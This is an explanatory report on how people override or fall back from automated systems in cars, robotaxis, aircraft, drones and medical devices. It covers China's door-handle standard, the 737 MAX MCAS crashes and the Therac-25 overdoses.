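A steering system can use electronic redundancy because the car needs control only until it stops, but a door may have to open after a collision has crushed the wiring and the battery has caught fire. To address this, China's mandatory standard GB 48001-2026 requires a mechanical release inside and outside every door except the tailgate. It covers passenger cars, light goods vehicles and multi-purpose cargo trucks, according to Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026).

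The standard allows hidden handles if they have a mechanical emergency function (Internet Info Agency, 2026), although news reports often describe it as a ban. In practice, the hand space it requires rules out many current designs. Internet Info Agency reported in February that about 60 per cent of the 100 best-selling new energy models in China had hidden handles.

The main requirements below come from Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details*, and the hand-space requirement comes from Li (2026), *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety*. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions for an assessor.

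| Subject | Requirement | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside handle | Mechanical release; must withstand at least 500 newtons without breaking or coming off | Disconnect the battery, then open each door from outside |
| Space for the hand | At least 60 × 20 × 25 mm, whatever position the handle is in | Fit a block of that size with the handle retracted, then try a gloved hand |
| Inside handle | At least one independent mechanical release per door, visible and unobstructed, on the door or within 300 mm of its edge | Ask somebody who has never seen the car to get out of the back seat |
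| Strength inside | At least 200 newtons, or 50 for an electronic button | Load the handle, then check that the door still opens |
| Markings | Permanent symbol of at least 10 × 7 mm; instruction text at least 6 mm high | Look for them at night with the cabin lights off |

For cars with electric latches, the manufacturer must also show that the doors open mechanically without tools after a power cut and after a crash test. Li describes the crash requirement as covering only a door on the side away from the impact. The standard allows a release that needs more than one pull. It also sets the height and position of the inside release relative to the seat, so that a seated person can reach it.

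The 500-newton figure measures the handle's strength, not how hard a person may have to pull it. A handle could pass the test and still be too stiff for a child to open, so a drafter who copies the figure should add a maximum opening force.

New models submitted for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet every requirement except the one for hand space, which applies to them from 1 January 2028. Models that already have approval must comply fully by 1 January 2029. Compliant and non-compliant new cars may therefore be on sale together for up to two years after the standard takes effect.

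### The deaths behind the standard

In November 2024 a Tesla Model S hit a tree in the United States and caught fire, killing all five people inside. Lawsuit documents described by TechNode allege that the crash damaged the power system and that the doors could not be opened in time. In October 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and caught fire in China, and the driver died after passers-by failed to open the doors, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026).

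China had announced the standard in May 2025, five months before the Xiaomi crash. The industry ministry's (MIIT) project proposal, *汽车车门把手安全技术要求*, already listed handles that stopped working without power, broke too easily, trapped fingers or were hard to find. The death in that crash added pressure to a project that was well under way.

The number of cases is uncertain. Gasgoo cites national accident data showing that accidents caused by door-handle malfunctions rose 47 per cent in 2024 and that hidden handles accounted for 82 per cent of them. Without the number of accidents, those percentages are of little use for judging the size of the risk. A stronger argument for the standard is that a latch that needs electricity cannot open when the power fails.

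In August 2026 Tesla and eight other manufacturers announced recalls of about 4.3 million cars in China, including 2.98 million Teslas. The Chinese regulator complained that the inside emergency releases were similar in colour to the surrounding trim, as Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reports. Tesla is adding labels and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision.

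The labels address a real problem cheaply. Lowering the windows could also help, since a rescuer can reach through one for an inside release. But the window motor needs power and a working command, so the update may fail in the same crash that disables the door. Neither remedy adds a mechanical release to a rear door that lacks one. An assessor should treat the recall as an improvement to existing cars, not as evidence that they meet GB 48001-2026.

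### Action in the United States and Europe

The United States is moving more slowly. The petition that led NHTSA to start work on a door-release rule asked for the rule to cover cars sold from 2030. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Scientific American that this date was unlikely, because the work was not on the agency's 2026 agenda and similar rules had taken up to 15 years. In May, a House committee advanced a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

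A rule that required only inside releases would not help people who are unconscious, injured or too young to use them. An earlier House bill would also have required a way for rescuers to enter from outside, according to NPR's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026). NHTSA can order or influence recalls without a new standard, and it has done so over electronic handles on Ford and Fisker cars. But when AsiaOne reported on the Chinese recalls, no manufacturer had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in America.

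In Europe, UN crash-test rules require that at least one door in each row that has doors can be opened without tools after the test. Passing shows that a door opens after one kind of crash, but not that it will open after the battery has gone flat in a parked car. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approves Teslas for sale in the European Union, said in October 2025 that European regulators would strengthen the rules on escape and rescue, according to Li. Euro NCAP (2025), the consumer crash-testing programme, added a post-crash safety stage to its 2026 ratings, which can embarrass a manufacturer but can't keep a car off the market.

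### What manufacturers say about mechanical releases

Manufacturers adopted flush electric handles for their looks and to reduce air resistance. A mechanical release adds a cable or linkage, and an existing door may also need new pressings. The extra weight is small compared with that of an electric car's battery. Gasgoo accepts that changing existing models will cost manufacturers money in the short term, but expects the standard to reduce their risk of recalls later. The long transition lets manufacturers make many of the changes during redesigns they had already planned.

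Misuse is a more serious objection. A child could pull a rear release on the motorway, and using the mechanical lever every day may damage a window that normally drops slightly before the door opens. NHTSA notes that Tesla's manual tells owners to keep the lever for when the car has no power. But a control that people never use is hard to find in smoke. One good solution is a single handle that works the electric latch when used normally and a cable when given a longer or repeated pull. The Chinese regulators' project proposal also asked for protection against handles operating by mistake when a car rolls over.

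Some engineers would prefer a second battery or a capacitor that stores enough energy to open the latch. This can work well after an ordinary battery failure, and the electronics can unlock every door without waiting for an injured person to act. But a crash may break the wires between the backup and the latch, and a backup that has lost its charge looks the same as a charged one. The best arrangement has electronics that unlock the doors automatically and a cable for when the electronics fail.

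### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

While regulators are putting mechanical handles back into doors, some companies are removing the driver's controls altogether. One reason is that a drunk or frightened passenger who grabs the wheel of a driverless taxi could cause a crash that the automated system would have avoided. Another is that removing the controls makes room for seats that face each other.

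American standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, and FMVSS 135 still requires a foot-operated brake. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer if the alternative design is safe enough. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. In 2025 it promised faster decisions on exemptions. That August it let Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, demonstrate on public roads a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. A month later it announced plans to revise its standards on gear selection, windscreens and lights for such vehicles. A House bill in early 2026 proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year.

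A company with 2,500 exempt vehicles can send a technician to each one that gets stuck, but if the limit rose to 90,000, it would need a method that police officers and tow-truck drivers could use without waiting for a technician. A regulator granting an exemption from the brake-pedal rule should therefore ask what replaces the pedal for people outside the vehicle as well as for passengers.

California has gone furthest on this point among American states. A 2024 law, AB 1777, requires companies from July 2026 to give emergency services a dedicated telephone line and to equip each driverless car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. Officials can also send a message telling a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must act on it within two minutes. Rules that the state's motor vehicle department adopted in 2026 require companies to answer emergency responders within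 30 seconds and to have plans that explain how to reach a vehicle's manual override. The voice link and the area message may both fail if a disaster takes down the mobile network.

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operating area. According to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the standard sets requirements for activating and leaving automated mode, and Level 3 cars must monitor whether the user can take over. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety file and confirm the results with tests.

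Shanghai has a more practical rule for test and demonstration vehicles. If a driverless car becomes immobilised, the company must send somebody to it within 15 minutes, even if the remote connection to the car has not been restored. Fifteen minutes is still a long time if the car is blocking a fire station. Each remote safety officer may supervise only one car by default, but the city may approve up to three.

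### When robotaxis stop together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that staff could not keep up. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day. The company said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

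Stopping was sensible for one uncertain car, but dozens stopping at once obstructed other road users, including emergency vehicles. The cause was a shortage of remote staff, which inspecting a single car would not have revealed. A regulator can test for such a shortage by requiring a company to simulate a city-wide outage and measure how long the last car in the queue waits for an answer.

There were earlier warnings. In June 2022 a group of Cruise robotaxis blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours until employees came to move them. In August 2023 about ten more stalled in the city's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. In March 2026 about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan after what police described as a system failure, some on fast elevated roads where it was dangerous to get out.

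People at the scene had few options. Passengers could call the company or open a door and leave, which is safer at a junction than on an elevated road. Other motorists could only drive around the stopped cars. Waymo's cars still have a wheel and pedals, so trained responders can switch one to manual driving and move it. A vehicle like Zoox's, which has neither, has to wait for remote help, a technician or a tow truck.

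Stopping at once can also be safer than trying to clear the road. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Its software had misjudged the collision and chosen the wrong safe state. An exterior button that only held the car still would not have helped in those few seconds, but it could protect rescuers by keeping the car from moving again while they reached under it.

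Responders who use such a button to lock a vehicle's brakes also need a way to release them and push or tow the vehicle, which may be safe for a rescuer but still block an ambulance. For vehicles without pedals, a regulator could require both controls to be behind a locked panel and to work without the mobile network or the driving computer. The lock would deter pranks, but it would also prevent a bystander who arrived before the fire brigade from using the controls. An acceptance test should cut the vehicle's network connection, disable its driving computer and time how long a trained firefighter takes to immobilise it and then move it out of the lane.

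## Aircraft: overriding automation when stopping is not safe

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its override has to be a manual fallback. It must disconnect the software and leave the pilots with an aircraft they can control in the time and with the strength they have.

### Switching off the autopilot

On large aircraft, pilots can turn off the autopilot with a thumb switch. The US rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR), requires a quick disengagement control for each pilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, such as a sidestick. Switches on the thrust levers turn off the autothrust, which sets engine power. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot switch without looking and press it without changing their grip.

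A startled pilot may pull on the controls, so the guidance calls for the autopilot to disengage under a force that shows intent, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into the seat. It gives 25 pounds, about 111 newtons, as a suitable threshold on some aircraft, except during the approach to landing. The regulation sets no figure but requires that overpowering the autopilot create no hazard.

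That requirement matters because a pilot and an autopilot can work against each other. In 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots pushed the nose down while the autopilot steadily tilted the horizontal tail to raise it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The FAA guidance now warns against automatic trim that opposes the pilot.

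In normal conditions, disengagement must cause no more than a minor disturbance. After a failure, a disturbance that causes non-fatal injuries is permitted, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. A light and a sound distinct from every other cockpit warning must alert each pilot to the disengagement. Even with these protections, a crew may be unable to fly the aircraft after the automation disengages, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009.

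The manufacturer must also assess what happens if the switch doesn't work. If a second way to disengage the autopilot is needed, the FAA looks for one that is independent of the first, easy for both pilots to reach and unlikely to fail unnoticed. It accepts a disengage bar on the autopilot panel but not circuit breakers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS 25.1329, with nearly the same wording. The US revision of 2006 brought the two rules closer together, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). An assessor can use one test for both. With the autopilot engaged, a pilot pulls gradually harder on the controls while instruments record the force at which the autopilot disengages, any trim movement and the jolt that follows.

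### Controls that must survive a failure

Switching off the autopilot leaves other software running. Many aircraft have programs that adjust the controls while a pilot flies by hand, and a separate rule, 14 CFR 25.672, covers their failures. The rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires that a pilot be able to begin countering a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the faulty part or by moving the flight controls in the normal way.

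Its companion, 25.671, requires that the aircraft can continue to a safe landing after specified failures and jams, and that pilots can still control it if every engine stops. FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) confirms that this rule also covers trim and stability systems. EASA has matching provisions under the same numbers.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also tightened the rules on hidden failures, partly because of new technology such as fly-by-wire, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the actuators.

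### From cables to electrical backup

| Design | What remains if the computers fail | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cables with powered assistance, as on the Boeing 737 | The same cables, without hydraulic help if necessary | A cable jams, or air loads exceed the pilots' strength; the control feels stiff or stuck |
| Fly-by-wire with limited mechanical backup, as on the Airbus A320 | Pedals for the rudder and a hand wheel for the horizontal tail | Both need hydraulic pressure, and control is coarse; a fault may stay hidden until a check |
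| Fly-by-wire with electrical backup only, as on the Airbus A380 | A separate, simpler electronic unit with its own sensors and power | A shared design error or loss of power; monitoring catches many broken parts but may miss a design error |

The A320, in service since 1988, has a mechanical backup mainly so that pilots can hold the aircraft steady while they restore a computer. The backup gives them much less precise control than the sidestick.

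Regulators could accept the third design because their rules specify a result and don't require a cable. The manufacturer has to show that no single failure prevents a safe landing and that any combination of failures that could prevent one is extremely improbable, conventionally about once in a billion flight hours. Airbus gave the A380 two families of flight computers with different hardware and software, plus the backup unit. Some actuators have their own electric pumps, so they can work if hydraulic pressure is lost. Airbus also had years of experience with electronic controls from the A320 family by then. Removing the cables saves weight and eliminates a source of jams.

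But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate the figure by flying. The case rests on analysis, which, as with nuclear plants, is weakest on shared design mistakes. An assessor should ask for evidence that the backup can fly the aircraft with every main flight computer off. If the manufacturer relies on the backup for landing, the evidence should cover landing too.

### The automatic trim on the 737 MAX

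Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed despite having a mechanical link: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

The MAX's engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2022). To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail, or stabiliser, to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder to keep the nose up.

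The original MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so pilots could not stop it by switching off the autopilot. They could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

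Boeing had also removed an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted nose-down trim. MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down while the pilot pulled, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who instinctively pulled back could therefore no longer stop the trim that way.

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the captain disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor using two cutout switches between the seats. He turned the power back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again, and the flight landed safely.

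The next day's crew apparently didn't know that MCAS existed and never used the switches. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond with the existing procedure. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, investigators found that such assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The final Indonesian report also faulted the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

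### The crew that used the switches

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to use the cutout switches if MCAS issued unwanted commands. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used them four months later.

Seconds after take-off, the left sensor showed an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall. When the flaps came up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units (one unit is one degree). The captain trimmed back only slightly. MCAS started again, and this time he stopped it with the electric trim, which left the stabiliser at 2.3. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed.

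The switches worked, so a third MCAS command did not move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still more than two degrees from its earlier position, and the pilots had just disconnected the motor that could have moved it back quickly.

The only remaining way to move the stabiliser was a hand wheel beside each pilot, which turns the stabiliser's screw through cables. Moving the stabiliser one degree takes about 15 turns, so returning it to the earlier setting would have taken about 35 turns. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

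Air loads made the wheel hard to turn. The pilots were pulling back to hold the nose up, which deflected the elevators at the rear of the stabiliser and put a heavy load on its screw. Ethiopian investigators concluded that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with the stabiliser 2.5 degrees or more out of position, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The aircraft was flying at more than 330 knots when the crew used the switches, and soon exceeded its 340-knot limit. Air loads grow roughly with the square of the speed, so at 340 knots they are about 2.4 times those at 220.

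For more than two minutes the pilots pulled with an average force equal to the weight of 43 kilograms. They then restored electric power, apparently to use the motor, but made only two brief trim inputs. MCAS started a fourth time, and the aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds later.

French investigators placed more emphasis on the crew's handling. They criticised the captain for trimming too little and for leaving the thrust high as the speed rose, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. Lower speed would have made the wheel easier to turn. But the captain was getting a false stall warning, and a pilot who fears a stall wants more speed. Older 737 manuals described briefly easing the pull on the control column, turning the wheel while the load was lower, then pulling again. The aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and the Ethiopian crew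 had little to spare.

### Would the old switches have helped?

*Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) compares the flight manuals of the 737 NG and the 737 MAX. On the NG, the left switch could disable the pilots' electric trim, and the right switch could disable only the automatic trim. On the MAX, either switch disabled both. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that the older arrangement would have let the Ethiopian crew turn off MCAS and still use the electric trim motor.

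Boeing replied that its procedure had always called for both switches, so the change matched what pilots already did. Doug Moss, an airline pilot and consultant, defended the simpler action, arguing that people are poor at troubleshooting while pulling on the controls to save their lives. Two pilots told Baker and Gates they knew of no procedure that used only one switch.

Lemme is right that the old arrangement offered a better option, but a crew following the old procedure would still have lost the use of the motor. Crews would have needed a new instruction and practice to use that option. A true motor runaway is a different fault, and stopping it requires cutting all the power. Two clearly labelled controls could handle both faults if pilots had time to choose between them.

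The Ethiopian flight shows that an override can work as designed and still leave people unable to recover. A requirement should therefore specify the worst condition from which a person must be able to regain control. An acceptance test for a trim cutout should begin after the software has moved the stabiliser, with the aircraft at its highest permitted speed and the false alarms sounding. The test should require pilots of ordinary strength to return the aircraft to level flight.

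### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set the terms for the MAX's return. MCAS now compares the readings of two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. It may activate only once for each high-angle event, and it must leave the stabiliser where pilots can control pitch with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands.

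These changes make the hand wheel less important, which is more reassuring than another instruction to use it. Boeing kept the MAX's arrangement of cutout switches. The FAA also required tests in which pilots turned a mock-up of the wheel so that engineers could measure their strength, and it found that the system complied up to the maximum operating speed. This finding is hard to compare with the Ethiopian one unless both assume the same error in the stabiliser's position, so an assessor should ask for the figures at each combination of speed and position.

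Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also calls for realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. After two years, new airliner designs would need a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022 Congress waived that deadline for MAX versions still awaiting approval, but required a further check on angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

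### Qantas flight 72

Software can also accept false data on an aircraft that has several sensors. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The flight computers normally handled a spike in angle-of-attack readings by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Because of a flaw in the program, a second spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended.

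The computers treated the spike as a dangerously high angle and pushed the nose down. The captain, already flying by hand, pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first because the sidestick acts through the same computers. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. A second pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

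The pilots had no simple control for turning off the faulty protection while keeping the rest of the system. Airbus crews can force the computers into a simpler mode by switching off two air data units. After frozen sensors put a Lufthansa A321 into an unwanted descent in 2014, EASA ordered emergency instructions for switching off the units. This also removes protection against a real stall, so the crew must be confident that the readings are false.

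Even a perfect switch would probably not have prevented the first injuries on the Qantas flight, because the nose dropped within seconds. Airbus changed how the computers filtered the readings. Where software can cause harm faster than a person can react, a rule has to limit what the software may do as well as require an override.

### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, so that long flights could carry fewer crew. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of this idea and of flights with a single pilot. In 2025, the researchers reported that they could not show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two with current cockpits. They were concerned about undetected incapacity, fatigue, grogginess after waking and the loss of a colleague's cross-check. It was also unclear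 who would fly when the only pilot at the controls needed the toilet.

The Ethiopian flight supports that caution. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and while they were off, the nose rose when both pilots pulled but fell when only one did. Better automation could reduce the need for strength, but a lone pilot would still have nobody to question a mistaken decision.

Some light aircraft have an override that gives control to the automation instead of taking it away. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, chooses an airport and lands the plane. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. A pilot can take control back with the autopilot switch, including after an accidental press. Autoland is useful when the alternative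 is no pilot, but this does not show that an airliner can safely start a flight with only one pilot.

### When the radio link is lost

A drone's pilot is on the ground, so the override depends on a radio link. The FAA's existing rules for small drones, Part 107, generally require the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight. Flying it out of sight requires a waiver or other approval.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, at or below 400 feet, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Staff would supervise largely automated aircraft without steering them by hand, and could intervene through the software, for example by changing a route. A drafter should check these provisions against the text in force before copying them.

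If the link fails, a plan stored on board has to replace the person's decision.

| Stored response | Where it suits | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | Short interruptions | The battery runs down; the drone stays past its planned limit |
| Return to the launch point | A clear route home | Wind or an obstacle makes the route unsafe; tracking shows a delay or detour |
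| Continue to the destination | Areas where the signal is often weak | Someone has blocked the landing site; nobody can redirect the drone |
| Land or descend at once | Near an airport or another boundary | People or traffic may be below; the drone itself may not detect them |

The best response to a lost link changes along the route, so an operator may need several plans. Air traffic controllers need to know these plans in advance, because they can't ask the drone what it will do. Larger drones with transponders can broadcast the code 7400 to report a lost link.

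The stored plan is software and can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link and did not return as programmed. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

European rules for class C6 drones, which may fly beyond visual line of sight under set conditions, address this risk more directly. The pilot must have a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system, forces the drone down, and prevents it from flying on under power. This is close to an emergency stop, and it is acceptable only because the operator keeps people out of the area below.

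A termination command sent by radio needs a working link, even if its receiver is independent of the flight computer. An assessor should therefore jam the link and freeze the flight computer at the same time, over a closed range, and measure how far the drone travels before it comes down. If it can leave the cleared area, the operator needs a larger area or an independent onboard device that ends the flight without a command.

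## Medical devices: hardware interlocks and fallback modes

Medical devices use interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions, and fallback modes, which take over when normal control fails, often by continuing treatment in a simpler form. A radiotherapy machine is safe once its beam is off, but a ventilator needs a fallback mode because stopping can kill the patient within minutes. The best-known case for keeping interlocks independent of software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six known patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

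### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 as a successor to the Therac-20, whose computer added little more than convenience. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks blocked unsafe settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections on the new model and relied more on software checks.

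The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron treatment, magnets spread the electron beam over the treatment area. To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The worst danger was the high-current beam coming on with the turntable in the wrong position, and the computer both set and checked that position.

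In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program had already started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and a coding error made it miss changes during most of that time. Another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the machine fired the X-ray beam through the electron equipment. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of two tasks, and an operator who typed slowly would not have triggered it.

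The screen showed "Malfunction 54", a treatment pause, and a dose far below the prescription. The dose reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. Pauses were routine, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

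A different error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. During set-up the program repeatedly added one to a variable and checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam later came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light.

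| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Not established; probably software |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown; lower than in 1987 | Unknown |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Race condition |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Race condition |
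| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Counter overflow |

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads. Three of the six patients, including one who already had terminal cancer, died from complications of their overdoses. The treatment rooms had emergency switches, but the first Tyler dose probably took less than a second, so nobody could have reached a switch in time.

### Putting the hardware back

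The Therac-20 shared some code with the Therac-25. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which triggered the same error as at Tyler. That error had killed patients on the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, which is unusually direct evidence for independent interlocks.

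AECL was slow to accept that software was the problem. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, modified the design and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns a few months later, the hospital's staff ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of that claim. An earlier AECL safety analysis had put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

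Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL in November 1985 for an independent sensor on the turntable. It also wanted every dose-rate fault to force a full reset, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the hazard.

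The final repair plan, in July 1987, added a hardware circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. Until then the machine had needed three high readings before cutting the beam, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit still relied on the dose sensors that had been overwhelmed at Tyler. A separate position sensor and interlock on the turntable provided a check that didn't depend on measuring the dose. After any dose fault, operators now had to re-enter the whole prescription.

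Later design changes can make an independent hardware interlock depend on software again. Leveson warned in *The Therac-25*, an article written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Assessors therefore need to trace an interlock's wiring as they would an emergency stop's.

### Beams, breathing and surgical instruments

The current standard for radiotherapy accelerators, IEC 60601-2-1 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2020), distinguishes between interrupting and terminating irradiation. Staff can resume after an interruption without reselecting the settings, but must reselect all of them after a termination. The Therac-25 treated serious dose faults as interruptions, which allowed an operator to repeat an overdose by pressing one key.

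A simple test is to simulate a dose fault and then try to resume treatment with a single command, which the machine should reject. The machine should also record the dose already delivered, because switching off the beam prevents an overdose but leaves the treatment unfinished.

When a ventilator fails, the safe state for a patient who cannot breathe unaided is continued ventilation by other means. The usual manual fallback is a self-inflating bag that a nurse or doctor squeezes by hand. It needs no electricity and works independently of the ventilator's computer, but it requires one person's full attention. Ventilator manuals warn staff to keep another means of ventilation available, so the fallback depends on the hospital as well as the manufacturer. An inspector should check that the bag is beside the bed and fits the patient's breathing tube.

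The critical-care ventilator standard, ISO 80601-2-12 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2023), doesn't cover operating modes intended only for patients who do not depend on artificial ventilation. ISO does not consider the ventilator life-sustaining in those modes. A drafter should likewise base the requirement on how the patient is using the machine, because the same ventilator may help one patient breathe more comfortably and keep another alive.

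Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which builds on the general rules for medical electrical equipment. Those general rules require a quick and safe way to release the patient after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. Stopping the robot's arms prevents further movement but may leave an instrument gripping tissue inside the patient. On Intuitive's da Vinci robots, staff can open a stuck instrument's jaws with a small wrench before withdrawing the instrument. Acceptance testing should include cutting the power while an instrument is gripping model tissue, then timing how long the team takes to release the tissue without tearing it.

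### When an automatic dosing system loses its sensor

Closed-loop medical devices, such as an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor, measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. IEC 60601-1-10 sets out how to develop them, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends following that standard or an equivalent method. The guidance also advises that a fallback mode should not impede a user who needs to take over, and that the design should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

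Suppose an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor while its user is asleep. The user's glucose is somewhat high, at 9 millimoles per litre, so the pump is delivering three units an hour instead of the one unit that would keep the level steady. Each extra unit eventually lowers glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre. If the pump keeps delivering at that rate for an hour, the two extra units will bring the level down to 4, close to dangerously low. A second hour would add two more extra units, enough in theory to take the level below zero, and the user could lose consciousness long before it fell that far. Because injected insulin acts for several hours, much of the fall would still happen even if someone then stopped the pump.

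The table compares this case with an anaesthetic infusion that has lost its brain-activity sensor during surgery. The times are rough and vary with the patient and the drug.

| Response | Insulin at night | Anaesthetic during surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | High glucose and acid build-up can become dangerous within several hours | The patient may begin to wake within minutes; a paralysed patient cannot signal it |
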